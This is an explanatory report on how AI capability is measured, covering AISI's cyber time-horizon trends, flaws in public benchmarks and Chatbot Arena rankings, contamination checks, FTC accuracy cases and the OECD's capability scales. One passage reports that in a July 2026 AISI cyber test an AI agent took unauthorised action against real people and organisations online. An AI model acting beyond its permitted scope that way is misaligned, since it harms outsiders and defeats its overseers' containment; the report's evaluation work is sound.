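AISI's best-known trend measures models' ability by how long tasks take humans. The method comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Testers first establish how long each task would take a human expert. They then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to this length of time. The model's time horizon is the length at which its chance of success falls to 50 per cent. Finally, the testers fit an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models at each date, *L*(*t*) = *L*₀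 × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *L*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time in months.

The Trends Report shows the horizon for cyber tasks rising from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. The estimate is consistent with the endpoints, since doubling every eight months for 30 months multiplies the horizon by 2^(30/8), or about 13, which would take it from five minutes to a little over an hour. The report's summary states more loosely that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, but the doubling refers to the length of the tasks, not the success rate.

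AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gave a faster estimate, which AISI had calculated in February: the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold. The five-month figure that the British AI minister gave Parliament is probably this estimate, rounded.

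The new estimate uses a stricter threshold of 80 per cent, which is presumably what the minister meant by tasks that models "reliably" complete. At that threshold, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The period measured explains the shorter doubling time better than the threshold does. The later trend starts with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, whereas the December 2025 chart includes earlier, slower years. The threshold made no difference to AISI's November 2025 estimate, which was eight months at both 50 and 80 per cent. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar contrast between periods in its own tests with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, its doubling time was 9.8 months when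 measured from 2019 and 5.7 months from 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

AISI also checked whether any one model was responsible for the trend. When it left out each model in turn, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. The tasks are the weaker part of the estimate, because AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the longest was 12 hours.

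By spring 2026 those six tasks were too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Both models were well above the February trend, but AISI could no longer measure by how much. AISI had already made the test harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

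A constant token limit makes old and new models easier to compare, but AISI found that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit probably hides some of the recent growth. In a later post, *More compute, more capability*, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. A doubling time therefore depends on the tasks, token limit and scaffold as well as the models.

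Models soon completed the institute's harder tests too. By May 2026 a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. AISI then built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, and Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the new range in all 12 runs. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test, so the result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary user could get from it.

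### Confidentiality and outside checking

The Trends Report does not name the models or companies behind its trend lines. AISI says it wanted to show general trends, not compare developers. Anonymity also avoids a public ranking, which would encourage companies to game the tests and might lead a company that expected to come last to stop sharing its models.

AISI also withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone produce a dangerous virus has to include the correct steps, or at least the common mistakes, so publishing it would help people who want to produce one. As with any held-out test, secrecy also helps keep the test material out of models' training data.

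Outsiders have to trust AISI's results because they can't see whether one company or several produced the rises in a trend line, and they can't rerun a test with a better scaffold. For some tests they would also want to check the grading, because AISI uses language models to mark open-ended answers and says that validating these graders is a continuing concern.

Government testers can make serious mistakes. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The failure was in containment, not scoring. AISI disclosed it promptly, publishing its *Incident Report* a week after staff noticed unusual data transfers, but the public had to rely on the institute to investigate and report on itself.

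METR and Lyptus used their own tasks and found doubling times close to AISI's, so the trend is less likely to result from an error specific to AISI's secret tasks. But all three used the same basic method and could share its faults. Agreement on a trend also can't confirm a particular score, such as 61 per cent on a private biology test.

The case for keeping dangerous tasks secret is much stronger than the case for withholding model names. AISI named the models in its joint tests with the US in 2024, and it did so regularly in 2026, including in a joint report on the Chinese model Kimi K3. OpenAI still cooperated with tests that required it to turn off safeguards, so publishing names has not ended voluntary access.

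Naming the models also makes a claim easier to check. In December 2025 AISI used outside data to estimate that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. In July 2026 it published its own estimate for cyber tasks and named the models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as well on cyber ranges as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Readers can check the reported lag of four to seven months against these dates and test the same models on other tasks.

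AISI had planned to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but by the start of December 2026, almost a year after the first, it had not published a second. The trend updates it published in the meantime covered cyber capability, so its public trend lines for chemistry and biology still ended with models from 2025.

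## Why published benchmark scores came to be distrusted

AISI wrote private questions for much of its testing, but most AI scores the public sees come from open benchmarks, which developers usually run themselves. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published detailed evidence that officials can't take these scores at face value.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks, published between 2014 and 2024. Its seven authors worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they state that their views are not an official position. The Commission has a practical interest in whether benchmarks can be trusted because the AI Act mentions them in several provisions, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

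### Nine groups of faults

Eriksson and colleagues sorted the faults into nine groups. The table gives one finding from each.

| Group | A finding from the studies |
|---|---|
| Data and documentation | More than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other fields |
| Construct validity | Four tests of fairness in language software left terms such as "stereotype" undefined |
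| Social context | Most medical benchmarks did not match the needs that clinicians had stated |
| Narrow scope | Safety tests were almost exclusively in English |
| Commercial roots | Industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021 |
| Gaming | Only 4 of 24 leading language-model benchmarks supplied scripts for replicating results |
| Choice by popularity | Only a small minority of 3,765 benchmarks came into wide use |
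| Saturation | Several prominent benchmarks were older than chatbots |
| Unknown risks | ChatGPT revealed training data when told to repeat the word "poem" forever |

A high score can come from the wrong skill. One AI model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20 per cent. A hospital would want the model to find untreated patients, who have no drains.

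Safety benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. Another study in the review found that scores on many of them closely track general ability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety.

The review can't show how common these faults are. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critiques, followed the citations, and kept only works whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks. They left out most papers that propose new benchmarks and deferred discussion of remedies. A regulator can use the review as a list of things to check, but it would be wrong to conclude that 100 studies had tested benchmarks and found them all faulty.

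Eriksson and colleagues' main advice to policymakers is not to rely solely, or even mainly, on benchmarks for assurance that an AI system is safe. They also warn against choosing a benchmark by how often researchers cite it. A benchmark can become famous because it appeared alongside a popular model, and machine-learning researchers may cite a dataset because it helps them compare methods, even if it would be harmful as a guide to, say, criminal sentencing. They want a standard way of judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy for a given use, but don't think regulators necessarily need standard benchmarks.

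### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over a published ranking concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By May 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025). Because visitors could ask anything, the site seemed harder to contaminate than a fixed list of questions.

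The operators turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength π. It assumes that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*), so an AI model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75 per cent of contests. On the site's points scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52 per cent.

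*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and then published only the score of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten. Academic laboratories tested none. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the developer that tested 27 versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

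These counts are estimates, because Singh and colleagues identified the anonymous models by asking them who had made them, and models sometimes answer wrongly. The three months also included a major launch by Meta, so its total may be unusually high. But the count leaves out the site's specialised rankings, and Meta had 16 more private versions in the image ranking.

Most of the authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this, and the company's access also let them run an experiment.

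### How choosing the best score inflates it

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B model without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points (21/1.96), and two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Chance could therefore easily explain the gap, but a company that could choose between the two scores would publish the higher one.

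The gain grows with the number of entries. Suppose a company enters *N* identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,050. The best of the *N* scores will average 1,050 + 11 × *c*, where *c* is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

| Copies entered | *c* | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,050 |
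| 2 | 0.56 | 1,056 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,067 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,072 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,075 |

A company that entered 27 copies would gain 22 points on average without improving the model at all.

Real versions differ, so some of the gain from choosing the best is genuine. Suppose ten versions have true scores that vary around 1,050 with a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the standard error of each measurement. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 15.6 points (√(11² + 11²)), and the highest of the ten is 1,074 on average (1,050 + 1.54 × 15.6). Half of this 24-point gain comes from picking a better version, and half is luck. A reader who sees only the published score can't separate the two.

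In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Their simulations are a weaker guide to the size of the effect, because one passage of the paper puts the gain from ten versions at about 100 points, while another puts the gain from 20 versions at about 50.

### The operators' reply

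LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes these simulations. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, an amount Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test privately if the site had capacity.

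The estimate of 11 points is plausible, since it would follow from a standard error of about 5 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so about five times as many votes would reduce the inflation from 11 points to 5. Luck therefore probably inflates a score by something closer to 10 or 20 points than to 100, which is still enough to move a model past several others in a crowded part of the ranking.

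LMArena is also right that the luck fades, but it fades gradually. If a version receives 2,000 votes before its release and 2,000 afterwards, and the score pools them all, half of the lucky gain remains. The operators promised to mark such scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only when more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel. The developer in the example above had only ten versions, so its score would not be marked.

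The operators also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but this does not explain why the other scores should stay hidden. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena skipped this point in its first response, and that the missing scores would help people judge how well companies build models. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. NIST's face recognition test already had a similar rule against hiding poor results.

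### What developers learn from being tested

Private testing also gives developers data. When the site sends a visitor's prompt to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can keep the prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. LMArena objected that the paper undercounted open models, and put their share at 40.9 per cent. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent, which brings the total for both categories to 38.6 per cent.

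Prompts from one month are useful the next because people repeat some of them. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model in the same way, except that 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples came from the Arena. Another AI model then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rates were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent respectively. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the versions scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the extra Arena data did not make the model more knowledgeable.

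LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a separate test without human voters, and that one cannot draw firm conclusions about the live ranking from the result. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with Arena rankings (98.6 per cent). But this correlation comes from models in general and might be weaker for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is better evidence that developers can train for a particular style of test than that they can double their success with real voters.

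The ranking is also weakened when the operators stop showing older models to visitors. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had nearly or completely disappeared from the contests, although the operators publicly listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but left the contests early keeps a score from when few prompts tested that skill. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway changed the order of the others.

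### Four ways to detect contamination

Training on prompts that resemble a test is hard to distinguish from outright contamination. Evaluators have four main ways to look for it.

Evaluators can check for memorisation by testing a model on items written after its training data was collected. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. GPT-4 regularly solved problems classed as easy that were added before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems added later. A drop to zero within one difficulty class is strong evidence of memorisation. A smaller drop would be ambiguous, because the newer problems might be harder.

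Fresh items also stop being fresh once they are public, so evaluators have to keep writing new ones and retesting older models to keep the scores comparable. They will repeat some old items by accident, as the Arena's visitors did.

Evaluators can instead rewrite existing items, changing the wording or numbers but keeping the difficulty the same. In the invented network-repair test, 20 leaked solutions raised a model's score from 70 to 76 per cent. If the evaluator changes the device names, addresses and faults in all 200 items, a model that has memorised the solutions should fall back to about 70 per cent. The method is sensitive because the evaluator can compare each item with its rewritten version. But it can miss a model that has trained on many rewritten versions and recognises the pattern behind them. It can also raise a false alarm if the rewriting makes the items confusing, so evaluators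 should try both versions on people or on models that can't have seen the originals.

Comparing public and private versions of a test avoids the need for rewriting. The evaluator writes one large pool of items, publishes half and keeps the rest secret. If a model does much better on the public half, it has probably seen those items, but a smaller gap may be due to chance. With 200 items in each half and scores of 76 and 70 per cent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200), or 4.4 percentage points. The six-point gap is then too small to rule out chance, even if contamination caused all of it. With 1,000 items in each half, the standard error would be 2 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

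The private half may not stay private either. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's online service gives the developer the questions, as the Arena's operators do. NIST avoids this in its face recognition tests by running the software on its own computers, but the developers of the leading closed language models rarely give outsiders a copy to run.

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test items, but the result depends on the search rule. In a study of repeated prompts, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of December's prompts had returned in January by exact match, and 9 per cent by a looser search for very similar meaning, so the exact search alone would have missed almost a fifth of the repeats. Both searches could miss translations and loose paraphrases. A search can also overstate the problem, because a model may have learned nothing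 from a test item that appeared once in an enormous collection of text.

Outsiders usually can't search training data for test questions because developers keep the data secret. They depend on developers to report any overlap, and an October 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues found such reports for only nine of 30 models. None of the four methods is designed to catch a model that cheats during the test.

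### Who writes benchmarks and which ones developers report

Even an uncontaminated score can mislead if the developer has chosen which tests to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 per cent appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements.

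If a public body copied these scores into a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each developer, most of the cells would be empty. To compare the models, it would have to run the missing tests or estimate the missing scores.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI changed the benchmark's label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A summary that grouped scores by developers' labels would list the same benchmark under several abilities.

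Industry employed 43.9 per cent of the benchmarks' authors, academia 39.0 per cent and government 0.4 per cent. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share was 49.3 per cent. These are percentages of people, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors, such as Humanity's Last Exam, can affect them far more than one with five. Developers had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, more than half of them from 2025. This is a clearer sign of a conflict of interest, because the same company influenced the questions, ran the test and announced the score. A developer may still write a good test, since it knows where its models fail.

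Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, which received more than 60 per cent of its mentions after researchers reported in July 2025 that some of its chemistry and biology answers were wrong. This is weak evidence, because the test was new that year and its use might have grown even faster without the criticism. Only about 18 per cent of its questions are in chemistry, biology or medicine, so a developer could also have judged the rest sound.

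None of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or for resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. But Baack and colleagues studied only announcements, and developers usually put safety results in longer technical documents.

### Accuracy claims under consumer law

Governments can also filter out misleading scores by punishing or forbidding unsupported advertising. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are false or lack evidence. Two recent FTC cases concern the accuracy of AI products.

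IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems. It told business customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market, and its website claimed "zero gender or racial bias" and training on millions of faces. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, uses NIST's published test results as evidence. In December 2023, the company's algorithms did not rank in the top 100 in NIST's test by false negative rate, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images.

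People disagree about what it means for software to be unbiased. In a statement printed with FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2024), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that equal error rates are only one possible definition. He still supported the charge, because a company that does not say what it means must be able to back up every reasonable interpretation of its claim. NIST had struggled to find one fair summary of demographic differences, but under Ferguson's reasoning the FTC does not need one, since the company is responsible for defining its claim and supplying the evidence.

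The settlement, which became final in January 2025 according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025), forbids IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias without "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must test objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. For 20 years the company must also document how it tested, how many images and people it used, and any information that contradicts the results. The requirement to record contradictory information addresses selective disclosure, but the company does not have to publish that information.

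Workado sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had taken a free model from the internet and never tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The advertised figure came from their results on academic text. On other text, their best result was 74.5 per cent, and the model identified only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts.

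The FTC's own press release from April 2025 simplified these numbers. It gives the accuracy on general text as 53 per cent and quotes an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2 per cent is the share of AI-written texts that the model identified, and accuracy also depends on how it classifies human writing. If that figure and the overall accuracy of 74.5 per cent come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model classified *x* per cent of the human texts correctly, where (53.2 + *x*)/2 = 74.5, so *x* = 95.8. A coin toss would wrongly label half of human texts as AI-written, while this model would mislabel about 4 per cent. The advertisement was still badly wrong, but the difference matters to a teacher worried about accusing innocent students.

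The FTC's order bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, notify customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that Workado must post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. The FTC announced its final approval in August 2025 (MLex, *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado*, 2025), more than a year after the company had stopped making the claims listed in the complaint.

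Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC could rely on measurements already published by NIST for the face recognition software and by the Norwegian students for the text detector. A case against a company that advertised the best of 27 private leaderboard scores would be harder, because the FTC would first have to obtain the other 26.

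## The OECD's scales of AI ability, 2025 and 2026

Officials can find even an accurate benchmark score hard to use. In *From PISA to AI*, OECD staff gave an example in June 2025: OpenAI's o1 model had scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but the score doesn't show which human abilities the model can replicate, or whether AI is ready for use throughout the economy. PISA is the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, and the staff hope to build something similar for AI.

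The OECD released a beta (trial) version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. The indicators are nine scales, each covering one human ability, such as language or vision, and each divided into five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, while a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. Experts judge which level the best existing systems have reached.

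The project took five years. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* reports that the team tried three sources of evidence in 2021 and 2022: (1) expert judgements of how AI performs on education tests, (2) expert judgements of how it performs on complex occupational tasks, and (3) results from direct tests of AI systems. The indicators combine test results with judgement. By the OECD's count, 32 experts wrote the chapters of a companion technical report and another 25 reviewed them.

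Economists who study automation often divide jobs into tasks, but the team chose abilities because the economy has thousands of distinct tasks and only a few basic abilities. Human abilities also change slowly, as the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues, so the scales should remain useful until AI surpasses people, whereas a benchmark can become saturated long before then.

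### The language scale

The language scale has six dimensions: how well a system handles meaning, whether it works with text or speech, how many languages it covers, what knowledge it can draw on, how well it reasons and how it learns. Graham, who co-wrote the scale, had earlier mapped language benchmarks onto a framework of human language ability for the OECD. The table summarises the scale's five levels.

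| Level | Meaning, knowledge and reasoning | Languages and learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, with no world knowledge or reasoning | One language, text only; follows rules that people wrote | Keyword search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language and solves basic problems | The best-resourced languages; may need retraining to improve | Analysing sentence structure |
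| 3 | Reliably gets the meaning right, with some logic and social reasoning | A variety of languages; improves through fine-tuning | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Interprets context and analyses complex subjects with web-scale knowledge | A highly diverse set of languages; learns continuously | Dialogue |
| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, and thinks critically with real-time knowledge | Any language, from a small dataset; adapts throughout its life | Describing videos |

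Researchers have thousands of language tests to choose from. For its language scale, the OECD took half of the field's roughly 40 types of task, including translation and question answering, and considered at least one major benchmark for each. It then matched AI's performance on these tasks to the scale's levels. The match can change, because organisers often make their benchmarks harder as AI improves.

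The experts put GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, at level 3, and Apple's assistant Siri at level 2 because its knowledge and reasoning were weaker. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* placed language models such as GPT-4o at the threshold between levels 2 and 3, because they reasoned poorly, "hallucinated" (stated false information as fact) and could not learn dynamically. The experts still chose level 3 because the models had most of the other abilities described there. The objection about learning is odd, since level 3 requires only fine-tuning, and continuous learning does not appear until level 4.

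To choose this rating, the experts had to decide how much a weakness in reasoning should count against a strength in knowledge. No benchmark score determined the rating, and the OECD's general method sets no numerical pass mark for a level.

The OECD also gives two versions of the rule for reaching a level. Its overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of the ability described at that level consistently and reliably. Its chapter on method says that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level, although a specific system may lack some of them. For example, a system might reach level 4 on two of the six language dimensions, level 3 on two and level 2 on two. It would meet the level 3 description on four of the six, so it would be at level 3 if "most" is enough but at level 2 if the rule is "all".

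### How the other ratings came about

The OECD accepts many kinds of evidence, including formal tests, competitions and analyses of individual systems. Experts judge whether each test is relevant and what its results mean. When no good test exists, they estimate the level themselves. The nine ratings are therefore based on very different kinds of evidence.

| Ability | Rating, November 2024 | Leading systems |
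|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planning programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories |
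| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The metacognition scale, which concerns how well a system judges its own knowledge and reasoning, has one of the more systematic methods. It draws on three existing benchmarks, which respectively test whether a model can identify the information it needs to answer a question, tell if a fact is knowable, and handle conflicting evidence. The metacognition each question demands was estimated on the same five levels and compared with how well language models answered. General benchmarks were also used to separate questions that demand metacognition from those that are merely difficult.

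Even this method requires someone to decide what counts as success. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of level 1 questions correctly, 85 per cent at level 2, 60 per cent at level 3 and 30 per cent at level 4. It reaches level 2 if the pass mark is 80 per cent and level 3 if the pass mark is 50 per cent. The OECD's full description of the scale puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", but the summary table shows level 2. For language, the experts chose the higher level in a borderline case.

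The OECD's vision rating draws on a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that performed their task fairly reliably. Half were at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The rating also draws on scores for 32 component skills, such as detecting motion, based on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. The OECD describes the applications and component skills as converging evidence that level 3 is the highest level with robust performance. The agreement is useful, but ChatGPT's answers add little to it, because a language model learns about computer vision from much the same literature that was already reviewed for the scores.

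Where benchmarks were lacking, the experts examined well-known systems. GPT-4o and AIBO both received a 2 on the social interaction scale. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. For knowledge, learning and memory, the author inferred from systems' designs what they could store, retrieve and learn.

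Creativity has the weakest evidence. No comprehensive benchmark existed, so the OECD relied on examples. It gave AlphaZero the highest rating it gave any system, level 3, for finding surprising strategies in board games. But level 3 also requires a system to integrate ideas across domains, and AlphaZero learns each game separately. The OECD is also inconsistent about language models. It says that novelty and surprise are apparent in recent foundation models, which include language models, but then says that most generative systems struggle to surprise. The overview rates language models at level 2.

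### Criticisms and the missing tenth scale

In late 2024 the OECD asked 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education to review the scales. Some assessed the whole framework, and others the scale closest to their own field. After this review, the OECD acknowledges limitations including overlap between scales, gaps in coverage, inconsistent use of benchmarks and a failure to address several AI systems working together.

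The most serious of these limitations is that some scales compare AI with average humans and others with experts. On the creativity scale, a system at level 4 matches the general population and one at level 5 matches world-class creators. On the vision scale, level 5 is human sight. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but most people would not reach that level on creativity.

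José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the metacognition scale, later co-wrote a paper on comparing AI with humans more exactly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about "human level" often mislead when the people in the comparison come from a narrow group, and proposes calibrating test items against the world's population. AISI's comparison of models with biology experts has the same limitation, since those experts are a narrow group.

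The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination. Systems overcome it at level 5 on the knowledge scale and think critically at level 5 on the language scale, but they critically evaluate their own knowledge from level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD attributes the inconsistency to experts' different views of how hard hallucination is to fix, and says it may harmonise the scales later.

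The experts drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release. The OECD included the draft in the technical report later in 2025 but does not explain the omission in its summary of that report. One likely reason is that the indicators are meant to cover the abilities people use in their jobs, and employers cannot list consciousness as a job requirement. Scientists also have no accepted test for consciousness in machines. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on an EU website, lists consciousness as one of ten established indicators, without distinguishing the draft scale from the nine released ones.

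### Ratings from November 2024

The experts settled their ratings in November 2024, about seven months before the OECD published them. They judged a preview of o1, an early reasoning model, too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. They left its successor o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for the next edition, which the OECD's staff promised for early 2026.

That edition was late. The team's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on the European Commission website Futurium, still described the indicators as a beta version and named updating them as a priority for the year. The post had drawn comments by February 2026. In June 2026 the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new ratings.

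The OECD had also planned a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago. It would cover abilities that public benchmarks don't test, and might give early signs of progress on them. The OECD meant to recruit the panel in 2025 and launch the survey in 2026, but the project's page listed no survey by June.

The repository of tests did open, and researchers can submit a benchmark or other evaluation to it. The OECD and its experts then decide whether the test is suitable for future ratings. In May 2026 the OECD was still inviting contributions and described a comprehensive collection as an aim. Submissions could fill gaps, but submitters may favour tests on which their own systems do well, much as developers do in their announcements. The repository also can't bring the ratings up to date until experts use it to rate newer systems.

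The delay matters most for problem solving. The OECD's staff put language models at level 1 on this scale in 2025, below symbolic planners at level 2, because language models hallucinate and are brittle. At the rate AISI estimated, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 14-fold in 18 months. That trend covers only one field and can't be converted into a level on the OECD's scale. But in AISI's simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into an unfamiliar company network in every attempt, so it is plainly a better problem solver than the systems the experts rated.

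### From abilities to occupations

In May 2026 the OECD used the scales to estimate which occupations AI could affect over the next five to ten years. Its AI exposure measure compares the abilities an occupation requires with those of current AI, and produces an "AI Capability Gap" index. A low gap means AI is close to having the required abilities, so the occupation is more exposed.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* outlined the method in 2025. First, analysts survey job experts on the level of each ability that a sample of occupations and tasks requires. They then use AI-based techniques and statistical inference to extend these judgements to the rest of O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations, and to its European counterpart. Finally, they calculate the gap between the required levels and AI's ratings.

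One of the OECD's examples is a teacher adapting lessons to different students. The OECD tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI is rated 3 in language, 2 in social interaction and 2 in problem solving, so it falls short by two, three and two levels. A simple sum of these shortfalls gives a gap of 7.

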